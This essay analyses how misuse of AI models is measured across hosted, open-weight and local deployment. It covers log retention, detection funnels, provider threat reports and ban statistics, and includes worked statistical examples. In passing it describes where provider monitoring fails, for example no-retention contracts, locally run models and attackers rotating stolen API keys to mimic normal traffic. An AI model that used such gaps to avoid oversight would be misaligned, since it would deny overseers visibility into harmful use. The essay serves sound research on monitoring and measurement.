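# Observability bias in estimates of AI misuse across hosted, open-weight and local deployment

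## Misuse rates, deployment modes and who can see misuse

Observability bias is the error that arises from comparing things that are not equally likely to be noticed. Epidemiologists call it ascertainment bias or surveillance bias, and they meet it when one hospital finds more disease than another because it tests more of its patients. Counts of artificial intelligence (AI) misuse have the same problem. Much of what is known about this misuse comes from companies that run AI models on their own servers, keep records of users' requests, and search those records for fraud, hacking and other abuse. When people download a model and run it on their own machines, no company receives a record of what they do with it. If most known cases involve company-run models, the reason may be that those models attract more misuse, or that nobody could see the rest.

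The essay *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* lists six sources of evidence that defenders can use to learn about AI-assisted hacking: tests of what models can do, defenders' own use of AI to find weaknesses, publicly available attack tools, criminal forums, forensic work after a break-in, and model providers' usage logs. Only the forensic work and the logs regularly tie AI to a particular attack. The logs are much more detailed than the forensic work, but they don't cover attackers who run a model independently.

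### What a misuse rate measures

When comparing ways of using AI, it is safest to define misuse by what the user does. Misuse is then the deliberate use of an AI system to commit or prepare an act that harms other people, such as fraud, computer intrusion or the making of sexual images of children. This definition excludes accidents and malfunctions. It also excludes mere breaches of a company's usage policy, because companies may forbid different things and a person running a downloaded model has no provider to enforce any policy. Developers attach licences to the models they release, but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, doubt that such terms achieve much, and cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban.

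A misuse rate is the number of misuse events divided by exposure, which *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines as "the opportunity for harm to occur". In practice, exposure is an amount of use, such as the number of accounts or requests. Without it, we cannot tell whether misuse events are increasing because the technology has become more dangerous or because people are using it more.

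The numerator and denominator of a misuse rate both need a unit, and the choice of unit can reverse which model looks worse. Suppose two gangs carry out the same fraud, and each deceives 40 people. One uses a company's hosted model, keeps losing its accounts, and opens ten in turn, sending 2,000 requests in all. The other runs a weaker model on its own computer, where a request costs next to nothing, and sends 100,000. Counted by account, the hosted model has ten cases and the local model has none, because it has no accounts. Counted by request, the local model looks fifty times worse. Counted by operation or by victim, the two are equal, with one operation and 40 victims each. Similarly, when a provider reports 832 banned accounts, the number of people or schemes behind them may be much smaller.

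Public databases of AI incidents can mix units, with some entries describing single events and others whole populations. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which contributors compile mainly from news articles, for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold rise. The number of harms those entries described rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, because a couple of the 2025 entries covered whole populations of users or chatbots. Using company figures and usage statistics, the researchers' best estimate was that such conversations rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, a factor of about 1.7. All conversations in which users sought support over self-harm roughly tripled in the same period, so the share in which the chatbot responded harmfully fell. Counts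 of misuse have the same problem with units, although this case concerns chatbot failures.

Exposure is even harder to measure when harm is deliberate. Deployment statistics cover ordinary use, but attackers "declare nothing", as Mengesha and colleagues put it, and failed attacks go unreported. The researchers tried to classify trends in AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms and in deepfake scams, but the evidence was insufficient in both cases. They could classify the trend in voice-cloning fraud only by using a broad population as the denominator instead of the people criminals had targeted. They reasonably call this denominator weak.

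### Where hosted, open-weight and local use overlap

A deployment mode is the way a user reaches a model, and comparisons usually cover three. A hosted model runs on a company's servers, and users reach it through an app or an API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another. An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numerical parameters that fix its behaviour, anyone can download and modify. Local deployment means running a model on hardware the user controls, where no outside party sees prompts or outputs by default. The categories overlap. A model can be both hosted and open-weight, because the first depends on who operates the computer and the second on what the developer has published.

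Open-weight models can also be accessed through hosted APIs. *Beyond Release* (2025), a paper on how people gain access to generative AI, reports that DeepSeek v3 is available through APIs from its developer and from third parties, while Meta's Llama 3.1 is available only through third-party APIs. *OllamaDrama* (2026) explains that Ollama, a program for running open-weight models on one's own machine, can also pass requests to models in the cloud. A person using "local" software may therefore be using a hosted model. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) reports that common ways of setting up Ollama can also leave a privately run model reachable from the public internet.

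Counting misuse depends mostly on who operates the machine that produces the output. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), which proposes a way of tracing AI agents to the people behind them, makes this distinction. Calls to a proprietary model, or to an open model that a company serves, pass through a vendor and are tied to an account there. A model run on the operator's own infrastructure leaves no such vendor record. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) distinguishes the developer who trains a model, the deployer who runs it and the user who sends requests. A company that offers its own chatbot is both developer and deployer. With a downloaded model, one person can be both deployer and user, and controls that depend on a platform are then no longer effective.

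### Who holds the logs, who reads them and who can act

The table splits the three modes into narrower categories. Its entries are based on the terms that large providers had published by November 2026, but individual contracts vary.

| Deployment mode | Who holds the logs | Who may read the content | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app or API, default terms | The developer, commonly for about 30 days | The developer's automated systems and, in some cases, its staff | The developer |
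| Access through a cloud reseller | Usually the reseller; on some terms the developer too | The reseller's automated systems and authorised staff | The reseller; sometimes the developer too |
| No-retention contract | The customer, if anyone | The customer; the provider's automated checks see requests as they pass | The provider, acting on limited alerts; the customer, for its own users |
| Open weights served by a third party | The host, often for billing data and other metadata only | Often nobody once the request has ended | The host |
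| Open weights on a rented server | The server company holds identity, billing and usage records; the operator holds any prompts | The operator | The server company, by closing the account |
| User's own device | The user, if anyone | The user | Nobody outside |
| Stolen key or account | The same parties as for the service that the key opens, under the victim's name | The same parties | The provider or the victim, once either notices |

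Ordinary use of a developer's own service is the best-observed deployment mode. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days, and these may include prompts and responses. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a minimum retention period of 30 days for the company's most capable models on every platform that offers them. Developers keep these records because misuse often does not show in a single request. Anthropic explains in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that the most sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each exchange and discards it at once will miss the pattern.

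Hosted models are not necessarily monitored, however. OpenAI lets approved customers keep their content out of its abuse logs and makes them responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its existing checks for these customers examine each interaction separately. A newer option looks for patterns across interactions, but OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, and its staff never see the text unless the customer shares it. Anthropic is introducing a scheme that lets customers store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts and sends alerts to their teams. In the meantime, it allows eligible firms to use its newest models with no data retention, though its live classifiers (programs that sort requests by risk) still run and it can still enforce its rules.

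Under these arrangements, someone may well detect the misuse, but whether a public count includes it can depend on a bank or a hospital deciding to report it. Visibility also varies by type of misuse within the same contract. For example, OpenAI retains images for manual review if its systems flag them as possible child sexual abuse material, even when it retains nothing else.

Resellers put another company between the developer and the user. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, sells access to other firms' models through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS stores any retained inputs and outputs itself and does not share them with the firms that supplied the models. How much it retains depends on the model. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it keeps all traffic for up to 30 days unless the customer has an exemption. For most OpenAI models, it keeps only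 the traffic that a classifier has flagged, but this rule does not apply to OpenAI's open-weight models.

Under its 2025 terms for OpenAI models on its Azure cloud, Microsoft allowed only its own authorised employees to review flagged prompts, and it did no human review for customers with an approved exemption. DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud company, stores no prompts or outputs when customers use third-party models, so what anyone can see depends on each developer's retention terms. A developer's published count may therefore omit misuse of its model through a reseller.

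Companies that serve open-weight models often keep even less data. Together AI does not store new customers' prompts or outputs unless they turn storage on, though it keeps usage records such as model names and timestamps. Fireworks AI's *Zero Data Retention* describes a similar default for open models, except that one interface keeps conversations for 30 days unless the customer opts out. These policies do not rule out automated checks while a request is being processed, but they leave investigators no text to search afterwards. Anyone who classes these services as hosted and assumes that hosted use is monitored will therefore mistake missing records for evidence that no misuse occurred.

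On a rented server, the customer installs the model and the provider supplies only the hardware. According to Heim and colleagues in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), providers hold customers' names, card details, IP addresses and hours of hardware use, some of which a customer can fake. By design, they typically cannot retain or inspect customers' code and data. They can easily close an account, but when the paper appeared they could not shut down one particular model without looking at that content. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) raises the possibility of monitoring such customers through confidential computing, hardware techniques that allow checks on data while keeping it hidden, but says this might require technical advances.

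When a model runs on the user's own device, no cloud provider can see misuse. Özcan and colleagues stress that people can copy and redistribute released weights indefinitely, so the developer cannot withdraw the model.

When someone steals a key, logs may exist but identify the key's owner instead of the thief. AWS's *Resource Hijacking* describes an intruder who takes control of a customer's identity, sends prompts to models on Bedrock and may resell the access, while the account holder pays the bill. Anthropic has found such theft hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. If the victim has a no-retention contract, the provider may not keep the thief's prompts either.

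### From event to record

Misuse that somebody has seen may still not appear in a count. Mengesha and colleagues describe the path into a public incident database as a funnel with six filters, and an event must pass through all of them. The two gangs' identical frauds would have quite different chances of getting through.

The harm must first be detectable. Victims of either gang may notice that their money has gone, but a provider's logs can expose only the gang with the hosted accounts, possibly before anyone has lost anything. The next step is attribution, in which someone recognises that AI played a part. The provider already knows this, but a bank's investigator has a persuasive email and a transfer, which may not show which tool wrote the message. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* describes attribution as the main weakness of forensic evidence and predicts that it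 will get harder as attackers learn to hide the signs.

Someone must then create a record, and the record must survive. A provider may keep logs for 30 days, but a gang using its own computer can wipe the disk at any time. The record must then reach someone who discloses it. Providers choose when to publish, and victims often stay silent too. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* cites a US Department of Justice finding that only 15% of cybercrime reaches law enforcement.

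The last two filters are whether the database captures the report and whether the event falls within its scope. The AI Incident Database depends on submissions, mostly from people who happened to read an article. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gathers news automatically, but it groups articles within a four-day window, so a story that returns after a week can become a second incident. The two databases also differ in scope. If a provider stopped a fraud in time, the AI Incident Database might include it as a near harm, while the OECD's monitor would class it, if at all, as a hazard rather than an incident.

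The chances of passing successive filters multiply. An event with an 80% chance of passing each of the six filters has a 26% chance of passing them all, while an event with a 50% chance at each has a 1.6% chance. A moderate difference at each filter therefore becomes a seventeenfold difference in the final record. A deployment mode's detection probability is the chance that a misuse event passes every filter between the event and the count in question, not only the filter called detection. The same mode can have several detection probabilities because some counts involve fewer filters than others, as a provider's own report does compared with a database built from the news.

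### The basic equation

These quantities fit together in a single line:

recorded cases = exposure × true misuse rate × detection probability

The equation assumes that every recorded case is genuine and that nobody has counted it twice. Write R for recorded cases, E for exposure, m for the true misuse rate and d for the average detection probability, with H for hosted use and L for local use. Dividing each side by exposure gives the recorded rate in each mode:

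R(H) / E(H) = m(H) × d(H)

R(L) / E(L) = m(L) × d(L)

Dividing the hosted line by the local line then gives:

ratio of recorded rates = [m(H) / m(L)] × [d(H) / d(L)]

The recorded ratio equals the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of detection probabilities, and counts alone cannot separate these two factors. A recorded ratio of 30 could mean that misuse is 30 times as common in hosted use, that observers are 30 times as likely to notice it there, or that some other combination of the two multiplies to 30.

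In a hypothetical example, 1,000,000 people use a hosted model, 200,000 run one locally, and 0.1% of each group misuses it once. That makes 1,000 misuse events in hosted use and 200 in local use. If the detection probability is 30% for hosted use and 1% for local use, the record will contain 300 hosted cases and 2 local ones. The counts differ by a factor of 150, of which a factor of five comes from the larger number of hosted users. Dividing by the number of users removes that factor, but the recorded rates are still 0.03% and 0.001%, so hosted use appears thirty times as prone to misuse even though the true rates are equal.

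Better arithmetic on the same numbers cannot rescue the analyst. Holding the hosted figures as they are, quite different worlds would yield the same two local cases:

| True local misuse rate | Local misuse events | Local detection probability | Recorded local cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0033% | about 7 | 30% | 2 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 1% | 2 |
| 1% | 2,000 | 0.1% | 2 |

The true misuse rate among local users is one-thirtieth of the rate among hosted users in the top row and ten times that rate in the bottom row. Choosing between the rows requires outside evidence about detection.

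Exposure may also be uncertain, and for local use it usually is, because nobody issues accounts. If the analyst assumed 2,000,000 local users when there were 200,000, the false gap would grow from thirtyfold to three-hundredfold.

When few cases are expected, chance adds to the error caused by the bias. If the expected number of recorded cases is two, the actual number will be zero about one time in seven. With a detection probability of 1%, a record of no cases among 200,000 users would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true misuse rate of up to about 0.15%, which is higher than the rate in the example. Özcan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the lack of widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety". This arithmetic supports their claim for poorly observed events, although an empty record is not evidence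 of danger either. An empty record rules out more when detection is more likely, so it is stronger evidence against a catastrophe that everyone would notice than against a small fraud.

### Why trends do not always escape the bias

Following a single mode over time can avoid the problem. If the equation compares local use this year with local use last year, the ratio of recorded rates equals the true ratio multiplied by this year's detection probability over last year's. If the detection probability has not changed, it cancels. For example, a monitor that consistently catches 1% of events will record twice as many when the true number doubles, apart from chance variation. Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to absolute figures for this reason, on the stated condition that the sources of bias are stable and the method of measurement is fixed.

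The way misuse is measured in hosted use changed repeatedly during 2026. In June, Anthropic introduced 30-day retention with Claude Fable 5, then let eligible customers opt out temporarily. The same month, AWS's *Data retention* told customers that prompts to Fable 5 on Bedrock would go to Anthropic, but AWS's later documentation says that AWS retains them and does not share them with Anthropic. If a new retention rule raised the detection probability from 10% to 30%, recorded hosted cases would triple even if users' behavior did not change. Recorded local cases would stay the same, so the apparent gap between the two modes would widen. Even if the detection probability within each mode is constant, a total across both becomes unreliable when offenders move from the monitored mode to the unmonitored one.

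Later filters can also change. Verizon's annual report on data breaches draws on police forces, insurers and forensic firms, and its contributors vary from year to year. Between the 2025 and 2026 editions, confirmed breaches at large financial organisations fell from 117 to 50, while the total for the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Mengesha and colleagues attributed the fall to noise and the change in contributors, and treated the figures for large organisations as only a noisy lower bound.

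## What providers find on the services they monitor

AI companies publish threat-intelligence reports, which describe operations they have stopped, and some also publish the number of accounts they have banned. Both records come from hosted use, where misuse is most likely to be detected. A case appears in either record only because someone looked for it, so the number of cases depends on how hard people searched as well as on how much misuse there was.

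### How a case comes to exist

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company investigates misuse. Investigators begin with a lead, which may come from automated detection tools, the team that enforces the company's rules, partner organisations or public sources. They read the account's activity to work out what the user was doing and identify the person or group behind it where the evidence allows. They then ban the accounts and use what they learned to improve the detection tools. The company shares its findings with governments, partners or the public "when relevant".

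Anthropic learned of the cases in its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) in different ways. Researchers who track Wagner, the Russian mercenary group, tipped the company off about a man using its Claude models to write pro-Russian material for a radio station in the Central African Republic. Staff who were already studying influence operations in the region found a French advertising agency that ran about 70 fake news sites. Internal detection tools picked up a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia. Anthropic might have published different cases if it had worked with other partners or studied another region.

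Providers often cannot identify misuse with detection tools alone. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) puts a "meaningful share" of threat activity in a gray zone, where a request to translate a text or modify some code could be innocent or abusive depending on its context. That context often comes from outside the service or from the user's carelessness. OpenAI linked one group of malware developers to Russian-speaking criminals because they posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel. Another user registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly sent phishing messages. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scam workers in Cambodia who asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". A more discreet criminal making the same requests would be much harder to distinguish from a translator or programmer,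 so these records probably overrepresent careless offenders and those someone else had already noticed.

Police records also depend on effort. Burglary victims usually call the police, but nobody calls to report their own drug possession, so recorded possession offences can rise steeply when the police search many more people, even if drug use stays the same. Misuse of a hosted model resembles drug possession in this respect, even when it has victims. A man who loses his savings to a romance scam has no way of knowing that the scammer translated the messages with ChatGPT, so he has no reason to complain to OpenAI.

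Past cases also influence what providers look for. After banning the accounts in the Central African case, Anthropic built automated detectors for the same behaviour, and it did the same after banning a fake-news producer in Bangladesh. This is sensible protection, but it makes familiar kinds of misuse easier to find, so they can make up a growing share of recorded cases even if their share of all misuse does not grow.

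Providers also largely decide for themselves which findings to disclose, apart from material such as child sexual abuse images, which US law obliges companies to report. OpenAI counted just over 40 networks that it had disrupted and reported between February 2024 and October 2025. A case need not be large to be published. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers only two clusters of accounts, both probably Chinese, which produced social media posts attacking American data centres and technology policy. OpenAI put the activity in the lowest category of its six-point impact scale, but said the cases mattered for what they revealed about the operators' intentions. The second cluster was also linked to accounts that were spreading false claims about OpenAI itself.

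### A year of hacking accounts at Anthropic

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose this subset of bans because they had enough detail about each account to compare its activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. They summarised each account's activity, extracted the techniques from the summary and matched them to the catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques.

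Most of the activity was preparation. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67%) used Claude to develop malware, while only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one machine to others inside a network the attacker has already entered. The median account used 16 techniques.

Four-fifths of the accounts misused Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting a model write and run programs. Partly because the study gives no figures for legitimate use of each product, this is not enough to show that coding tools attract more hackers than chatbots do. Selecting detailed cases may also have inflated the figure. A coding session leaves a long record of commands, files and error messages, while a request to a chatbot for a phishing email leaves little to compare with a catalogue. If accounts without Claude Code activity were only a tenth as likely to yield enough detail, the true share of banned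 hacking accounts that misused Claude Code would be 29% rather than 80%.

Guru and colleagues also found that an account's risk did not depend on whether the attacker used the chatbot, the API or Claude Code. Selection weakens this result too. If chat accounts had to be unusually elaborate to enter the sample, the study compared ordinary Claude Code attackers with exceptional chat attackers, which could have hidden a real difference in risk between Claude Code and chat attackers in general.

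### Did the attackers become more dangerous?

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up points for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution to the harm and the observed or potential impact. The study's most striking result is that the share of accounts scoring as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. If the two halves contained similar numbers of accounts, chance would almost never produce so large a gap. The researchers conclude that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, but they accept that "improved threat detection techniques may have contributed".

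Better detection would change the percentages only if it improved more for riskier accounts than for low-risk ones, because catching twice as many accounts of every kind leaves the mix as it was. In the first half of the study there were about 0.50 riskier accounts for every low-risk one, and in the second half there were about 1.28. For better detection to explain the whole rise, the chance of catching a riskier account, relative to the chance of catching a low-risk one, must have risen to about 2.5 times its earlier level. For example, if Anthropic first caught 10% of both groups and later caught 25% of the riskier accounts but still 10% of the rest, an unchanged population of attackers would produce roughly the published figures.

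That is a large change for six months, but not an absurd one, since a company has good reason to concentrate on its most dangerous users. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic has updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk attackers and extended other detection tools to cover the behaviour that the study linked to high risk. Because these changes drew on the study's results, they are more likely to distort the next comparison than this one. However, Anthropic usually learns from each investigation, and doing so during the year could have distorted this comparison in a similar way.

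The scoring could also have changed. Scores depend partly on Anthropic's safety classifiers, so a more sensitive classifier might lead to a higher score for the same behaviour. If many accounts were just below the medium-risk threshold, a small increase in scores would move many of them above it.

Guru and colleagues cite shifts in attackers' techniques as evidence of a real change. Between the two halves, searching for user accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%, while developing attack tools fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. Attackers seemed to be asking for more help after breaking in and less beforehand. This evidence is useful because it concerns what attackers did, not only how Anthropic scored them. But it comes from the same selected accounts, and better detection of attackers working inside networks would have produced the same pattern. The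 researchers also found that the most common techniques changed little and that the median number per account stayed at 16. Such a modest shift seems unlikely to account for most of the 22.6 percentage point jump in risk.

Some growth in dangerous use is plausible, since models became much better at this kind of work during the year, but we cannot tell from the study how much there was. Its further conclusion that the number of attackers using AI is growing does not follow from percentages within a chosen sample. A separate analysis of accounts that Anthropic learned about through outside tips would help. Better classifiers would not affect which of those accounts it found, so a similar rise among them would be evidence that better detection does not explain the whole increase.

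### Notable cases, and two groups of models with almost none

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas ranging from fraud to weapons development. Anthropic says the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose them as the most notable and novel. In one, attackers whom Anthropic linked to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations and used AI agents to rebuild their malware whenever a security product detected it. In another, a single French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations, mainly political parties and groups connected with them, and gained access to at least 14.

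These cases show what an attacker can do with a hosted model, but counting them would not show how often it happens. When providers choose cases for novelty, the number they publish can fall while misuse rises, because a method that merited a case study when one group invented it no longer does once hundreds have copied it. For example, Anthropic described one automated hacking campaign in November 2025 and reported less than a year later that the approach had spread to every class of attacker it investigated.

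The report also shows that misuse can be hard to detect even on a monitored service. The French-speaking activist worked for a month entirely on API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, using a program that switched between the keys so that the attack traffic resembled the owners' normal use. Criminals associated with ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, used one victim's key for about three weeks. Anthropic eventually found both, but its report would not include thieves who disguised their use well enough to escape detection.

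All of the hacking cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models, and it notes that safeguards greatly reduce their ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. Across all types of misuse, the only published case on those models was illicit distillation, in which someone uses a model's outputs to train another model. The safeguards may well have worked, but there would also be no hacking cases on record if few attackers had access to the models or if investigators missed the ones who did.

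Limited access must be part of the explanation. Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so the report can cover at most three months of its use. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview before any wider release. Criminals wanted such models, and one Russian-speaking group tried more than a dozen ways of reaching a pre-release Claude model and failed each time. This is evidence that Anthropic controlled access well, but not that its classifiers would have stopped the group if it had gained access.

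With usage figures for each model, we could judge how surprising it is that no hacking operations were found on Fable. Suppose investigators found 20 operations on the older models, and Fable had one-twentieth as much use. If misuse and detection rates were equal, we would expect one operation on Fable, and the chance of finding none would be 37%. If Fable had half as much use, we would expect ten, and the chance of finding none would be about 1 in 22,000. Only in the second situation would the absence of cases need an explanation other than low use.

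Guru and colleagues say that Anthropic's most capable models have real-time checks that block requests for ransomware or mass data theft. If these checks explain the lack of recorded cases, Anthropic should have records of many blocked attempts, and of accounts that tried Fable, were refused and went back to an older model. The number of blocked attempts per million requests, adjusted for false alarms, would show whether the safeguards stopped attackers or few attackers tried.

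A provider could find out how many cases it misses by having its own testers carry out realistic attacks from ordinary-looking accounts and counting how many the investigators catch. Reviewers could also read a random sample of traffic that no classifier had flagged. Outside evidence, such as malware that Google and other security firms recover from attacks, might reveal an operation on Fable that Anthropic had overlooked. Investigations take time, so the record for the summer of 2026 may still grow.

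### When each provider holds a fragment

When an operation uses several models, each provider has only part of the evidence. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI noted that using several models was increasingly common among the groups it banned. A propaganda network, probably Russian, used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video generators. A Chinese-speaking group used ChatGPT for phishing and malware, and asked how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model. OpenAI could not tell whether the group went on to do this.

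Anthropic has had the same difficulty. The fake-news producer in Bangladesh used Claude to generate at least 1,500 image prompts, but Claude could not make images, so the pictures presumably came from another company's model. An analyst who counts this as one operation on Claude leaves out the second model. If the other company also banned the producer and published the case, adding the two companies' reports together would count the operation twice. If neither company had seen enough to act on, the operation would not be counted at all.

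Providers occasionally link a case on their own service to one on another provider's. In 2024, OpenAI disrupted an influence operation that it called "A2Z", and it later linked the same actor to an operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025. OpenAI could do this because Anthropic had published enough identifying detail. Without that detail, the two cases would have seemed unrelated.

According to OpenAI's February 2026 report, a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to edit a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. Other status reports described a much larger programme with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts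 and locally deployed models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

OpenAI learned of the local models only because someone in the programme used a monitored service for editing. A count by deployment mode would understate the scale. It would show one banned account on a hosted service and no local accounts, while the user's reports describe an operation with hundreds of staff that local models helped to run.

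The description of the programme comes from the user, who may have exaggerated to impress superiors. OpenAI's investigators did find a hashtag and memes on several websites that matched the campaign against Takaichi. The posts did not appear to come from OpenAI's models, and the investigators could not establish which model, if any, had produced them. Most of the posts attracted almost no attention. The case is good evidence that a refusal on a hosted service does not necessarily stop an operation, but it does not show how often refused users turn to a local model.

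The same problem affects any attempt to learn which models attackers prefer. The two Chinese clusters in OpenAI's June 2026 report had used American AI to criticise American AI. OpenAI called this ironic, given the emphasis on local Chinese models in the programme it had described in February, and did not know why the clusters had chosen an American model. Clusters that chose a local Chinese model would not have had ChatGPT accounts for OpenAI to find, so its cases cannot show how unusual it was to choose an American one.

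OpenAI warns that "the fragmentary nature of the evidence" makes it hard to compare even the scams it has disrupted itself. Much of what it knows about their victims and earnings comes from what the scammers typed. In October 2025 OpenAI published a rare ratio, estimating that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to commit them. But a request to check whether a message is a scam is easier to recognise than a scammer's request for a friendly translation. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the true ratio is probably lower.

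### What ban totals count

Anthropic bans far more accounts than its threat reports describe. It reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026) and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). In 2025 it banned about 2,600 accounts for every one in the study of 832 hacking accounts, although the periods do not match exactly and many of the bans will have been unrelated to hacking.

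The nearly eightfold rise in bans over six months may not reflect a similar rise in harmful use, because Anthropic also bans accounts for other reasons. According to its help page on safeguards, an account can be banned for repeated breaches of the usage policy, for breaches of the terms of service, or for being opened from an unsupported country. Someone who uses a VPN to ask for recipes from an unsupported country can therefore lose an account without harming anyone. The published description of the totals has also changed. The two 2025 pages mention only the usage policy, whereas the two 2026 pages add the terms of service and the rules on supported regions. Anthropic may have started counting more types of ban, or it may have described the same count more fully.

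Users filed 52,000 appeals against Anthropic's bans in the second half of 2025, and the company reversed 1,700 bans, or about 3% of the number appealed. In the first half of 2026, there were 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals, or about 11%. Either Anthropic was making more mistakes among the bans that users contested, or it had become more willing to admit them. Either way, its enforcement had changed, so it is unsafe to treat the rise in bans as a rise in misuse. The small number of reversals relative to all bans does not prove that the other bans were correct, because most banned users never appeal.

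To turn these totals into a rate, we would need the number of accounts that could have been banned, which Anthropic's pages on bans do not give. Even with that number, we could not use bans per user to rank companies by how much misuse they attract. Suppose two providers each have ten million users, including 10,000 criminals. The first catches 80% of its criminals, and each of those opens two more accounts and loses them too, which makes 24,000 bans. The second catches 10% of its criminals once each, which makes 1,000 bans. The first provider would appear to have 24 times as much misuse, although it has the same number of criminals and better enforcement.

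One user could plausibly be banned several times. The fake-news producer in Bangladesh, for example, used 29 Claude accounts to evade limits and detection. Companies may also differ in whether they warn users before banning them and whether they count accounts that automated checks close within minutes of registration.

### Estimating misuse and detection together

Economists have faced a similar problem with inspections. A tax authority knows how much evasion its examiners find, but not how much they miss. The technique known as detection-controlled estimation, which Feinstein (1990), in *Detection Controlled Estimation*, set out, deals with this by modelling the offence and its detection at the same time. In its simplest form, an inspector either finds an offence or misses it entirely:

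Pr(offence on record) = Pr(offence) × Pr(detection, if there is an offence)

Pr(clean record) = Pr(no offence) + Pr(offence) × Pr(no detection, if there is an offence)

The second line distinguishes the method from ordinary analysis of recorded offences, because it treats clean records as a mixture of honest people and undetected offenders. One equation describes how the chance of an offence depends on the person, for example on income or occupation. The other describes how the chance of detection depends on the inspection, including who carried it out. The analyst looks for the parameter values that make all the records, including the clean ones, most probable.

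This is possible because inspectors differ. If three inspectors receive similar piles of cases and one finds four times as many offences as another, the difference must come from the inspectors. The table shows this for three imaginary reviewers at an AI company, who each check 10,000 randomly assigned accounts.

| Reviewer | Misusers found | Detection probability if each pile holds 100 misusers | Detection probability if each pile holds 400 misusers |
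|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80% | 20% |
| B | 40 | 40% | 10% |
| C | 20 | 20% | 5% |

Reviewer A is four times as likely as C to notice a misuser, whichever column is right. But we cannot tell from the reviewers' results alone whether A finds most misusers or only a fifth of them. Feinstein (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, explains that the relative size of effects is easier to estimate than the absolute level. If the probabilities of offence and detection both follow exponential curves, we can estimate only the product of their average rates from the data. The same is true if both follow straight lines, since doubling one and halving the other leaves every prediction unchanged. With other curves the method can find the absolute level, because a probability cannot exceed 100% and its curve must flatten as it approaches that limit. The answer then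 depends on choosing the right curve.

Feinstein's 1991 study applied the technique to good data, detailed audits of American tax returns for 1982 and 1985. Its model allowed for examiners detecting all, some or none of the evasion on a return. In each year, 43 examiners had handled at least 15 returns in the sample, enough to estimate a separate detection rate for each. Differences in detection rates explained at least as much of the variation in detected evasion as differences between taxpayers did. On average, the examiners found about half of the money. The estimated true total was 1.96 times the amount found for 1985 and 1.94 times for 1982. The 1982 multiplier had a 90% confidence interval of roughly 1.6 to 2.4.

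For 1987, Feinstein estimated a total tax gap of $83.7 billion. The US tax authority had reached almost the same total, $84.9 billion, by a different method. In 1976, staff with access to information that ordinary examiners lacked re-examined some returns and found considerable evasion that the first examination had missed. The agreement between the two estimates is reassuring because the methods differ so much. But Feinstein's model also estimated a somewhat lower detection rate for false deductions than for hidden income, which is a warning because false deductions leave a paper trail and should be easier to detect.

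An AI provider could use the same approach, but it would need data that threat reports do not contain. It would have to keep the results for every account its staff reviewed, including those they cleared, and record which reviewer or classifier version examined each one. It would also have to assign accounts to reviewers at random. Feinstein points out that if the best auditors always handle one type of taxpayer, that type will look more dishonest than it is. Similarly, a company that gives its best investigators the suspected state hacking cases will tend to overstate state hacking compared with petty fraud.

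The reviewed accounts must also include some that nothing has flagged. If investigators read only accounts flagged by a classifier, comparing investigators shows how much they miss among those accounts, but not what the classifier missed. The model would also need a term for false accusations. Feinstein assumed that examiners never find evasion where there is none, but a company that reversed 42,000 bans in six months can't safely make that assumption.

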